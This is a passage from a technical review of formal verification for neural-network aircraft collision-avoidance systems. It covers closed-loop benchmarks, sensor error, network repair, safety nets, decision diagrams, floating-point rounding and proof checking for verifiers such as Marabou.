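The two results are therefore compatible. Anyone can replay the ACAS Xu collisions, so the small-drone proof doesn't make them less credible. They don't show that the small-drone networks fail, because those networks have different weights and were trained on a different table, but they are a good reason to test the prototype's other 71 speed pairs. The prototype's table includes intruders at 1,200 ft/s and an ownship at 100 ft/s, but extends only to a range of 36,656 ft. In a head-on encounter at those speeds, the prototype would have 28 seconds to act, while ACAS Xu would have 47. Bak and Tran's method only requires running the networks,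 so it could be applied to the prototype's 50 networks without a new verifier.

It is also unclear whether compression caused the collisions. Bak and Tran did not replay them on the lookup table, which might give the same advisories.

### Two tools on the same ten encounters

Other analyses of the ACAS Xu networks found no collisions because they covered much smaller sets of encounters. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) defines ten encounters at equal altitude, including tail chases, a head-on approach and intruders closing from either side. Each encounter has fixed speeds and headings, but the ownship can start anywhere in a strip 10,000 ft wide and 400 ft long. The networks issue an advisory every two seconds instead of every second.

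NNV and nnenum, which both use star sets, found all ten encounters safe. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours. NNV therefore took roughly 820 times as long, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than to the paper's figure of about four.

Much of the difference in results comes from how the tools divide the starting states. NNV needs them divided in advance, while nnenum splits a set only when the network could give more than one advisory for the states in it. Both avoid a combinatorial explosion by recording which advisory belongs to which set. In an example with two possible advisories per step, this reduces the number of sets after ten steps from 781,250 to 512.

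The tools also treat the aircraft's motion differently. NNV bounds nonlinear equations with nine variables. nnenum simulates a few flights within each set and fits a linear approximation to them, which is much faster. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues don't describe any allowance for the approximation's error, so NNV's result is the stronger proof.

In two encounters, the tools disagreed about the advisory at one step. When the intruder approached from directly behind, the ownship positions from the two tools differed by up to 1,100 ft as a result. Small differences in the solvers or the flight models probably caused these mismatches. Both paths were safe, but the disagreement shows how a tiny numerical difference near a decision boundary can grow over an encounter.

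Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compare their complete success with the 75% of starting states that Clavière and colleagues could prove safe for intruders approaching from the sides. This is a weak comparison of the methods because Clavière's intruders first appear 8,000 ft away, while Manzanas Lopez's start at least 43,736 ft away, which leaves far more time to turn.

### A benchmark that ends with the full problem

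Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed eight tests of increasing breadth to fill the gap between single encounters and the whole operating range. The tests range from T1, which varies only the intruder's starting position, to T8, which varies the intruder's position, heading and speed and the ownship's speed. They ran a million random simulations of each test, first with intruders that fly straight and then with intruders that turn at a constant rate.

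| Test | What varies | NMACs per million, straight intruder | NMACs per million, worst constant turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | starting position | 2,333 | 10,607 |
| T3 | intruder heading | 2,258 | 21,898 |
| T6 | both speeds and heading | 22 | 1,680 |
| T8 | all of these | 8 | 599 |

The paper labels its rates both as percentages and as collisions per million. The table here treats them as percentages, which makes T8 agree with Bak and Tran's simulations, where about 11 encounters in a million ended in an NMAC.

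T1 and T3 have high collision rates because their fixed values put the aircraft close to a collision. In T8, which is the best guide to the whole range, a turning intruder raises the rate by a factor of up to 75. A proof that assumes straight flight therefore does not cover most of the collision risk in these simulations, although real intruders rarely hold a turn throughout an encounter.

Sheikhi and Bak considered T8 out of reach for the verification tools of 2023. Quantisation had already made it feasible to analyse the full range, but it changes the controller and becomes impractical with many more inputs. Sheikhi and Bak also proposed versions with position errors of 100 ft, imprecise turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second, but reported no results for them.

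### Vertical networks without a time limit

Results for vertical collision avoidance also conflict. Julian and Kochenderfer proved VerticalCAS safe, but Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for six of the eight previous advisories they tested. In one counterexample, the network reversed an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more into one to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more, and an NMAC followed six seconds later.

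The results differ partly because Teuber and colleagues analyse networks with 270 ReLUs, while Julian and Kochenderfer's have 125. The analyses also start from different states. Julian and Kochenderfer follow encounters from the moment the system begins to alert, or from the moment an intruder appears far above or below. Teuber and colleagues check every state from which a safe manoeuvre still exists, even if the network's earlier advisories could not have led there. Their guarantee has no time limit and covers late detections, but a counterexample may begin in a situation that the network would normally have avoided.

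Their method also lists every unsafe region instead of stopping at the first counterexample. It found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions, depending on the previous advisory. Even the two networks that passed when the intruder flew level had counterexamples when it could climb or descend.

### Sensor error at every step

None of the proofs above allows for sensor error. Local robustness covers one perturbed input, but in flight there is a new measurement, and a new error, every second. Write xₖ for the true state at second k, eₖ for the measurement error and aₖ for the advisory:

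measured state = xₖ + eₖ, where each part of eₖ stays within its bound

aₖ = the network's advisory for the measured state

xₖ₊₁ = the state after one second of flight from xₖ under aₖ

The system is safe only if the aircraft stay apart for every possible sequence of errors e₀, e₁, e₂, …. An error can affect the aircraft's motion only by changing the advisory, which changes the true state one second later. The next error then acts on that new state.

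If the network is robust to the error at every state the aircraft can reach, a safety proof that assumes perfect sensing still holds. If it isn't robust at some of those states, a single wrong advisory is often harmless, but a sequence of them can be dangerous. Suppose an intruder is almost straight ahead, and the measurement puts it slightly to the left one second and slightly to the right the next. If the network responds with alternating strong turns, an ownship at 186 ft/s moves only about 150 ft sideways in 30 seconds, short of the 500 ft it needs.

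The error bound also has to hold with a probability higher than 95%. If errors are independent, all 30 measurements in a 30-second encounter stay within a 95% bound only 21% of the time. If the 10⁻⁷ containment limit for ADS-B is applied to each measurement instead, the chance that any of the 30 exceeds its bound is about three in a million.

Julian and Kochenderfer included the error in the loop this way when they tried and failed to prove HorizontalCAS safe with a 5% position error. They enlarged each cell to find which advisories were possible, but used the original cell to compute the motion. For an intruder 7,020 ft away, a 5% error adds 351 ft on each side, so a cell 100 ft square becomes 802 ft square, with about 64 times the area.

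Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid some of the looseness that comes from propagating boxes or other shapes forward in time. For each state x and time t, they compute a safety value V(x, t), which is the system's smallest margin to the unsafe region between t and the end of the analysis under worst-case errors. A positive value means the state is safe.

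The calculation runs backwards from the end, where V is simply the distance to the unsafe region, written l(x). For a short time step Δt it amounts to

V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and min V(x′, t + Δt)

where x′ is the state after one step and the minimum is over all permitted errors. Standard Hamilton-Jacobi analysis looks for the best controller and assumes that it knows the true state. Lin and colleagues fix the controller instead, so only the errors and outside disturbances remain to be chosen, and existing solvers can handle the problem.

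If the controller is simple enough, the analysis can find the worst error exactly. This avoids the conservatism of bounding the controller's outputs, and for an unsafe state it gives a sequence of errors that leads to failure. For a neural controller, the analysis uses α,β-CROWN to bound the outputs over all permitted measurements and assumes the worst output in that range. The result is sound but can label safe states as unsafe. Both versions solve the equation numerically on a grid, so the guarantee also depends on the accuracy of that solution.

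Lin and colleagues tested a controller that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft within 10 metres of a runway's centreline. They proved it safe for 20 seconds from the aircraft's starting position, with error bounds wide enough to cover 99.68% of the errors in the test images. When they widened the bounds to cover 99.7%, the controller was no longer safe.

The other was a rover steered by a neural network in the dark, with position errors that grow by 0.1 metres per second. For each state on the grid, the analysis showed whether the rover could avoid obstacles for up to five seconds. Random simulation with 10,000 runs per state missed many states that the exact analysis of the original, non-neural controller identified as unsafe.

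In a simpler rover test with a constant error bound, the region that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs after 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. NNV encloses the reachable states in a box at every step, and the extra space in the boxes builds up over time.

Part of Lin and colleagues' method would suit a collision-avoidance system well, although they did not analyse one. A verifier can list which of the five advisories are possible within an error box, and the calculation can then use the worst of them. With both speeds fixed, the state has three variables, like the rover's. Letting the speeds vary adds two more, and a grid with 100 points per variable would then have 10 billion points for each previous advisory. The method would also have to cover encounters much longer than 20 seconds and model advisories that stay in force for a full second.

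## What to do when a check fails

A check can fail even when the network is not at fault. The counterexample may lie where two advisories are about equally good, the lookup table may contain the same error, or the violation may exist only in the verifier's over-approximation. Changing the network is the wrong response in all three cases, so the engineer should look for the cause first, starting with the test that takes the least effort.

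### Finding the cause

The first step is to run the network on the counterexample. If the network gives the expected advisory, the over-approximation produced a false violation, which tighter bounds or smaller boxes should remove. Some tools give no concrete input to test. MathWorks' robustness function returns "unproven" whenever its over-approximated outputs cross a decision boundary, even if the real outputs do not. The engineer then has to search the box for a counterexample and split the box if none turns up. The same function returns "violated" only if every input in the box gets a wrong advisory. MathWorks lists an incorrect expected label as one possible cause, so the label is worth checking before the network.

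Exact output ranges can also show that a failure is an artefact. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan, 2019) computes them for ACAS Xu networks by removing variables from a formula without changing its meaning. For example, "there is an x with y > x²" becomes "y > 0". Removing a network's inputs and hidden values leaves the exact range of one output. The solvers cannot handle a whole network at once, so the method goes layer by layer and suits small input boxes. The ranges of two scores can overlap even when one score is lower at every input, so the range of their difference is more useful.

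In a closed-loop analysis, the equivalent test is to simulate the encounter from a point in the flagged starting cell. A simulated collision confirms that the failure is real, but a safe flight does not rule it out, because another starting point in the same cell might lead to a collision.

If the violation is real, the engineer can next look up the same state in the table. If the table also gives the forbidden advisory, the network has copied it correctly, and training it to match the table more closely won't help. The fault lies in the property or in the costs used to compute the table, as with the rule violations that Boniol and colleagues found in the ACAS Xu tables. If an encounter ends in an NMAC, the engineer can replay it with the table issuing the advisories.

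The engineer recognises a boundary case by comparing the network's advisory with the table's advisories at the surrounding grid points (32 for five inputs). If the table gives weak left at some of these points and strong left at others, a network that gives either has only moved the boundary slightly. Boundaries between left and right turns need an extra check over several seconds of flight, because the advisory might alternate between the two.

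A fault is real if the network gives an advisory that the table gives at none of the surrounding grid points, such as strong right where all 32 have weak left. Splitting the box shows how far the fault extends, and simulating encounters that pass through the faulty region shows whether later advisories correct the error in time.

### Retraining and repairing weights

Adding the counterexamples to the training data and retraining helps less here than in most applications, because the training data normally include the grid states already. If the counterexample is one of them, the engineer can only give it more weight. If it lies between grid points, someone has to decide which advisory is correct there. Retraining can also fix one region and damage another, so repeated rounds can alternate between failures in the two.

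*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) repairs a network by changing the weights of a single layer. An optimiser searches for new weights that keep the error on the training samples low and stay close to the old weights. The repaired network must also satisfy the property at every sampled input in the faulty region. Repairing a hidden layer requires, for each sample, a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU from that layer onwards. Repairing the last layer is much easier because it has no ReLU, so the scores are linear in its weights.

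Majd and colleagues repaired the ACAS Xu network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 100 s. In the input region they chose, the network should advise only clear of conflict (COC) or weak left. Marabou found two areas where it advised something else, and repairing the last layer corrected the sampled points in both. The largest change to any weight or bias was 0.000098 for the first area and 0.00114 for the second. They do not report how often the repaired network still agreed with the lookup table elsewhere.

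The repaired network needs checking again, for two reasons. The optimiser enforces the property only at sampled points, so violations may remain between them. The new weights also affect every other input. A small network adapted from one in the paper shows how this can go wrong:

h₁ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + x₂ + 0.2)

h₂ = ReLU(0.01x₁ + x₂ − 0.11)

score A = 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.2

score B = h₁ − h₂ − 1

Here the highest score wins. At the input (9, 0), A scores 0.8 and B scores 1, but A should win. Raising the weight 0.01 to 0.02 fixes this, with 0.94 for A and 0.93 for B. At (100, 2), however, the same change turns a win for B (18.31 to 16.68) into a win for A (18.68 to 17.31). (The example as printed does not work. This version transposes its second weight matrix and replaces the test point (100, 20) with (100, 2).)

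Some of the old proofs may still hold after the repair. If no weight or bias in the last layer changes by more than d, and the values entering that layer add up to at most S, each score changes by at most d(S + 1), and the margin between two scores shrinks by at most twice that. With S = 100, the smaller ACAS Xu repair would reduce a margin by no more than 0.02, so any proof with a larger margin would still hold. The engineer would have to repeat the other proofs, and would also have to repeat the closed-loop analysis if any cell might now receive a different advisory.

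Repair is most useful for a few isolated faults, but it can fail. Majd and colleagues found cases in which no change to the last layer would make the network satisfy the property.

### Safety nets

A safety net leaves the network's errors in place and overrides them in flight. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built one for ACAS Xu as follows:

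1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Use a verifier to check that the network gives only those advisories anywhere in the box.
4. Store every box that fails, together with the table's entries for it.

In flight, a check module tests whether the current state lies in a box stored in the safety net. If it does, the system uses the table's entries; otherwise, it runs the network. The safety net also includes any box that the verifier cannot decide, so a timeout uses more memory but does not reduce safety.

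Damour and colleagues fixed the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s, the intruder's at 414 ft/s and τ at zero, which left 304,000 boxes to check. A fast method based on linear bounds settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes per network design. Two complete verifiers then needed 48 to 63 hours for the rest. Letting both speeds vary would give 36.8 million boxes, which would take eight to ten months to check at the same rate, though current verifiers are much faster. The team argues the chosen speeds are usually the worst case because slower aircraft get similar advisories. This argument is approximate, so the guarantee covers only that pair of speeds.

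Later papers disagree about the size of this hybrid. Christensen and colleagues put its networks at 122 to 218 MB, while Boniol and colleagues cite Clavière's 2023 doctoral thesis for a figure of at least 65 MB for each previous advisory. The layer sizes in the 2021 paper imply far less. Its two selected designs have 13,305 and 11,717 parameters, or 53 and 47 kB at four bytes per parameter, so even 45 such networks would fit in 2.4 MB. The paper puts the bounds of the failed boxes at about 4 kB for each design. It also states that the earlier ACAS Xu networks take up 150 MB, but a co-author, Pagetti (2023), gave 3 MB, which fits their layer sizes. The larger figures for the hybrid may contain a similar error. A few megabytes is more plausible, at least for the restricted case the team analysed.

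Christensen's team, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), has published safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS with all the code. The team builds them without a verifier, by running each network on every grid state and storing the states where its advisory differs from the table's, along with the correct advisory. In flight, the software rounds the measured state to the nearest grid state. If that state is stored, the software uses the stored advisory, and otherwise it uses the network. On a desktop processor this takes 20 to 46 microseconds.

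The sizes below are in MiB (1,048,576 bytes). The exception counts are calculated from the percentages, and the last row is a calculation for comparison.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid states | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct on | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
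| Whole safety net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of the best advisory in every state, one byte each | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues describe these totals as reductions of almost three orders of magnitude and slightly more than one, relative to a 4 GiB table for ACAS Xu. But the tables that these networks replace would take up only about 41 MiB and 1.2 GiB at four bytes per score.

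The last row shows a more serious problem. The DLR networks save little or no space for either system. They learn only which advisory is best and discard the scores, so a plain list of the best advisories does the same job without errors, and it is smaller than either safety net. The team estimates that a more compact format for the exceptions would shrink the VerticalCAS version to about 20 MiB, but a plain list with four bits per state would need only 17 MiB.

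A safety net makes more sense for a table larger than the small-drone one. The small-drone networks differ from their table in about 6.8 million grid states. Storing these exceptions in the DLR format, which takes at least 210 bytes each, would take 1.4 GB, more than half the size of the table. Packing them into four bytes each would reduce this to 27 MB, compared with 45 MB for a plain list of best advisories at three bits per state. That saving is modest and depends on careful packing. More accurate networks would increase it, since halving the errors halves the list of exceptions.

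### Agreement at grid points and over boxes

The two kinds of safety net give different guarantees. Suppose the table and the network both advise COC at 2,000 and 3,000 ft, but the network advises strong left at 2,500 ft. Running the network on the grid states does not reveal this error. A verifier that checks the whole interval finds it, and the method of Damour and colleagues then stores the interval as an exception.

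In the DLR version the error is harmless, because the software rounds 2,500 ft to a grid value before the network runs. This rounding makes the advisory jump at the edge of each grid cell, as in Jia and Rinard's method. If a later version passed the exact distance to the network to get smoother advisories, the guarantee would no longer cover the network's behaviour between grid points.

Agreement over boxes needs no rounding, but it is a weaker requirement near decision boundaries. If the advisory is strong left at one corner of a box and strong right at another, the network may give either one anywhere in the box. In 87% of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box.

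The right advisory between grid points is unclear. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original system interpolates the scores of neighbouring grid states, but Boniol and colleagues describe it as using the nearest state. MathWorks warns that the wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions. Engineers therefore have to choose a rule for reading the table before claiming that a network agrees with it between grid points. Even then, a safety net does not replace the analysis of whole encounters.

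### Replacing the network with decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues replace the network with a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests that merges identical parts. It stores the best advisory for every state. Suppose the rule is "strong left if the intruder is near and is either on the right or closing". A full decision tree for these three conditions has seven tests, but a diagram that starts with "near" needs only three. If the intruder isn't near, the advisory isn't strong left. If it is near, the diagram tests "on the right" and, if the answer is no, "closing".

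The ACAS Xu tables need more tests but work in the same way:

1. Number the grid values of each variable and write the numbers in binary. Six variables take 30 bits, and each of the five previous advisories has its own table.
2. Use a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit, so that neighbouring states share more of the diagram.
3. For each advisory, build a diagram that returns "true" for exactly those states where the table gives that advisory.
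4. Drop the largest of the five diagrams, because its advisory applies whenever the other four return "false".
5. Reorder the tests to make the diagrams smaller. For the table with strong right as the previous advisory, this cut the number of nodes from 902,180 to 483,638.
6. Combine the four remaining diagrams into one and convert it to C code.

The compiled code takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, or 11.9 MB for all five, compared with 944 MB per table for the originals. Dropping the scores shrinks the tables roughly tenfold, and the diagrams provide the rest of the reduction. Boniol and colleagues ran the generated code on every table entry and found no differences.

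The diagrams were also faster than the networks on average. On a BeagleBone Green, a small single-board computer, a diagram took 7 microseconds and a network took 514. These timings are rough, since the shortest desktop time for a network was 9 nanoseconds, too short for its roughly 13,000 multiplications. Both methods are easily fast enough for one advisory per second.

### The case for and against a network

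In the comparison by Boniol and colleagues, the five ACAS Xu networks did much worse on turn states than on COC states. The last column here shows what overall agreement would be if 90% of states were COC.

| Network | COC states | Turn states | Overall, if 90% are COC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% | 93.7% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% | 93.9% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% | 94.6% |
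| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% | 94.4% |

A network can therefore score 94.4% overall, as the small-drone networks do, and still give the wrong advisory in two out of five turn states. Distance has a similar effect. Damour and colleagues found that COC makes up 95% of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 ft but only 15% below 5,000 ft, so a network that always advised COC would score 95% at long range.

The comparison strongly supports using the diagrams when there is one intruder, even allowing for the different table used in training. They are exact at every grid state and small enough for most avionics. Engineers can also check rules on them, including rules that relate two inputs, without a neural-network verifier.

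The main objection to the diagrams is that they have no scores, which the system needs when there are several intruders. Suppose the scores for COC, weak left and weak right are 20, 5 and 6 for the first intruder, and 18, 30 and 4 for the second. Lower is better, so the best advisory is weak left for the first and weak right for the second. Weak right has the best combined score, whether the system adds the two scores for each advisory or takes the worse one. The diagrams would return only "weak left" and "weak right", with no way to choose between them. They also can't support the averaging of scores that ACAS X uses to handle sensor uncertainty. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger.

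This is a good argument for networks that output scores, like those in the small-drone prototype, but not for the DLR safety nets, which discard the scores as well. The argument is also limited because a safety net that corrects only the best advisory leaves the other scores approximate, and small errors in them could change the decision when the system combines the scores for several intruders. None of the proofs described so far covers that case.

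Someone would first have to build the diagrams for ACAS sXu, since Boniol and colleagues encoded only the ACAS Xu tables. The small-drone prototype has about a quarter as many grid states, so its diagrams might well be smaller. A designer could use them for encounters with one intruder and keep a network for encounters with several, but the advisories would then be approximate in the most crowded airspace.

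## Whether the proof holds for the software that flies

A verifier treats a network's weights and sums as exact real numbers. The drone runs compiled code that rounds the result of almost every addition and multiplication, and an engineer may have converted the weights to 8-bit integers to save memory. A proof about the exact network doesn't automatically hold for the compiled one. The proof may also be wrong because the verifier has a bug or makes rounding errors of its own.

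### How the order of additions can change the advisory

Networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic (float32), which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Between 128 and 256, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0000153 apart, and the processor rounds every result to the nearest one.

The system chooses the advisory with the lower score. Suppose weak left scores 200.0000153, the next single-precision number above 200, and the score of COC is the sum of 200 and four terms of 0.000007.

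| How the code adds up the COC score | COC score | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 200.0000280 | weak left |
| Starts with 200, then adds the small terms one by one | 200.0000000 | COC |
| Adds the small terms first, then 200 | 200.0000305 | weak left |

Each small term is less than half the gap between 200 and the next floating-point number, so adding the terms to 200 one at a time leaves 200 unchanged. Adding the four terms together first gives a sum large enough to change the result. Both orders are legitimate, and the choice depends on the compiler, the maths library and the processor. Manino, Farias and colleagues point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) that ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, leaves out such details.

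A flip like this seldom matters in flight, because two advisories with almost equal scores are about equally good. It matters more in a proof, because if a closed-loop analysis has ruled out "clear of conflict" (COC) in some cell and the flight software can still advise it there, the analysis has missed a branch of the encounter. Near-ties are also common in these tables, which is why the networks needed a special loss function in training.

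### Robustness claims that rounding refuted

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, published the first counterexamples of this kind. They worked with image classifiers and MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just declares the network robust around it.
2. Use the verifier to find the worst image within the permitted perturbation.
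3. Change the pixels of that image at random, by up to 0.0000002, until the real software misclassifies it.

They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of the same kind of network. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, and in 18 of those the software already misclassified the image from step 2. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases on an implementation that uses the Winograd algorithm, a fast way to compute convolutions, and in 8 on one that uses plain matrix multiplication on a graphics processor.

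CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds, could not prove robustness for any of the darkened MNIST images, so the attack had no false proof to exploit there. One might hope that loose bounds always absorb the rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. It declares an input robust if

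margin > L · ε

where L limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. Murray found false certificates for all three image networks tested, but only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. For ordinary test images and the usual perturbation sizes, the search found none.

Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates, and 204 and 370 on two other networks altered in the same way. A drone's network is unlikely to acquire such weights by accident, but the certifier did not detect the alteration, so finding that rounding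 is harmless in one network does not show that it is harmless in another.

A verifier that tracks rounding errors can still be wrong about the deployed code. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed this in 2025 with networks that contain a hidden switch, triggered by the number format or the order of additions. Slides from the automotive supplier Continental (2026) illustrate the effect of order in 64-bit arithmetic, where (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³ but (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 2. If a verifier adds the two ones first, its computed range contains only 2⁵³ + 2 and misses the result of software that starts with 2⁵³. The slides list a verifier that allows for different orders as upcoming work.

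### What it costs to include rounding

Most of the tools described so far leave rounding out. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among those that assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. Murray's remedy is to add a term to the test:

margin > L · ε + E

where E bounds the effect of rounding at every input within ε, not only at the centre. On the digit classifier, this lowered the share of certified images from 95.74% to 95.50%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though measurements from a more precise run of the network brought it back to 32.95%. In 64-bit arithmetic the extra term cost nothing, and in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no images at all.

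These results suggest running small networks in 64-bit arithmetic as a precaution, provided the processor handles 64-bit numbers fast enough. For the 50 small-drone networks, this would double the memory to only about 1.6 MB and make each rounding error roughly 500 million times smaller.

Another option is to verify the C code itself with general-purpose software verifiers, which model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 tasks, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of tasks and a wrong one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer, so they are unsuitable even for the six layers of a small-drone network.

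### Quantised weights

Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a few hundred values, which causes much larger errors than float32 does. If the largest weight in a layer is 1, 8-bit integers represent the weights in steps of about 0.008, so each can be off by 0.004. In a neuron with 30 inputs of size 10, these errors can add up to 1.2. A proof for the original network would still hold only where the margin is large, so it is safer to verify the quantised network directly.

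Integer addition has the advantage of being exact as long as the total does not overflow, so the order of addition makes no difference. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode the exact behaviour of integer-only processors as a mixed-integer program, so a proof also covers the rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest a similar remedy for floating-point hardware. If all inputs to a layer are multiples of s₀ and all weights multiples of s₁, every exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the rounding error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed result to the nearest multiple removes the error.

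### The competition's rule for borderline counterexamples

In earlier years, the organisers of the annual verification contest accepted a reported counterexample if it missed the stated constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. Suppose COC should have the lowest score, and its smallest lead over weak left anywhere in the box is 0.00005. A tool that reports a proof is correct, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool that reports the point with the smallest lead as a counterexample would also be marked correct.

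The 2026 rule treats inputs and outputs differently:

- The input must satisfy its constraints exactly.
- The organisers run the network on that input themselves, using ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor, and ignore any output the tool reported.
- If the output meets the forbidden condition exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output misses the condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose nothing.

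Using one reference program makes the scoring fair and repeatable, but it cannot settle the borderline cases, because that program rounds too. In the example with a score of 200, COC would beat weak left in a program that starts with 200 and lose to it in one that adds the small terms first. The contest's choice of program does not determine which result the drone's software will produce. Exact arithmetic would not settle these cases either, because it gives the file's mathematical result, which may differ from the flight software's rounded one. The tolerance is also fixed, while rounding errors grow with the scores. It covers six float32 steps at a score of 200 but less than one at 3,000.

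### Checking the verifier's own work

A claim that no counterexample exists depends on a large, complicated program working correctly. Jia and Rinard mention that both Reluplex and MIPVerify have occasionally given wrong answers on large benchmarks.

Marabou builds the certificates for its UNSAT answers using the method in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022). As it tightens the bounds on a variable, it records which combination of equations justifies each new bound. When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the recorded combinations prove that the current branch is impossible.

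Some steps in the proof need more than linear equations. For example, in the small network from the hand calculation, a violation needs a COC score s = f₁ + f₂ of at least 2.6. In the branch where the first ReLU is inactive, f₁ = 0. The input of the second ReLU, x₁ − x₂, is at most 2, so its output f₂ is also at most 2. This bound on f₂ relies on the ReLU and not on a linear equation, so Marabou stores it separately as a lemma. The equation f₁ + f₂ − s = 0 then cannot hold, because its left side is at most 0 + 2 − 2.6 = −0.6.

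A checker goes through the whole tree of splits and does four things:

1. It compares the query at the root with the network and the property.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches cover both states of a ReLU.
3. For each lemma, it confirms that the bound behind it holds and that the step follows a permitted rule.
4. At each leaf, it combines the equations as recorded and confirms that the result cannot be zero.

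Isac and colleagues tried the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, and Marabou reported 113 of them as UNSAT. The check failed on 77 of the proofs' 1.46 million leaves. A more precise solver, cvc5, confirmed that all 77 were impossible, so Marabou's answers were still right. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, with some of Marabou's bound-tightening features switched off. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which ran before the proof began.

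Proof size limits the method because the proof grows with the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can be exponential in the number of neurons. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, found that many of the stored lemmas are unnecessary. Their dependency analysis works backwards from each leaf and deletes lemmas that no leaf depends on. A further step, minimisation, removes lemmas if the contradiction holds without them. In the branch above, the total was −0.6. If the lemma had only lowered the bound on f₂ from 2.5 to 2, the total without it would still be negative, at −0.1, so the proof could omit it.

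They ran 180 ACAS Xu queries with 16 GB of memory and a limit of five hours each:

| | Original proofs | Dependency analysis | With minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average proof size (leaves and lemmas) | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 |
| Average checking time | 66.4 s | 8.7 s | 7.8 s |
| Average verification time | 266 s | 300 s | 295 s |
| Queries proved | 82 | 107 | 104 |
| Out of memory | 57 | 0 | 11 |
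| Out of time | 0 | 29 | 21 |

The averages cover only the queries that every version solved, which are the easier ones. Minimisation made the proofs 82% smaller, but dependency analysis alone proved slightly more queries. Even so, 29 queries ran out of time, whereas the fastest tools that don't produce certificates decide each ACAS Xu query in the contest within two minutes.

The proof checker also needs to be verified. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that Marabou's checker is part of the same C++ program as the verifier and uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. They formally proved that its core, the step that confirms the contradictions, is correct, but they have not yet proved this for the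 whole program. On proofs from a robot navigation task, the replacement took 106 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for Marabou's checker. If that ratio held for ACAS Xu, the replacement would take four or five hours to check even a minimised proof.

*TorchLean* (2026) applies the same idea to other verifiers. It treats their bounds and certificates as untrusted and checks them with a small program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A correct certificate rules out a false result caused by a bug in the verifier. But Marabou's certificates describe a network that computes with real numbers, so they don't cover rounding on the aircraft's computer.

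### From the proof to the aircraft

The simplest protection against rounding is to demand a minimum margin between scores. In each robustness query, the engineer replaces the condition y_l′ ≤ y_l with

y_l′ ≤ y_l + μ

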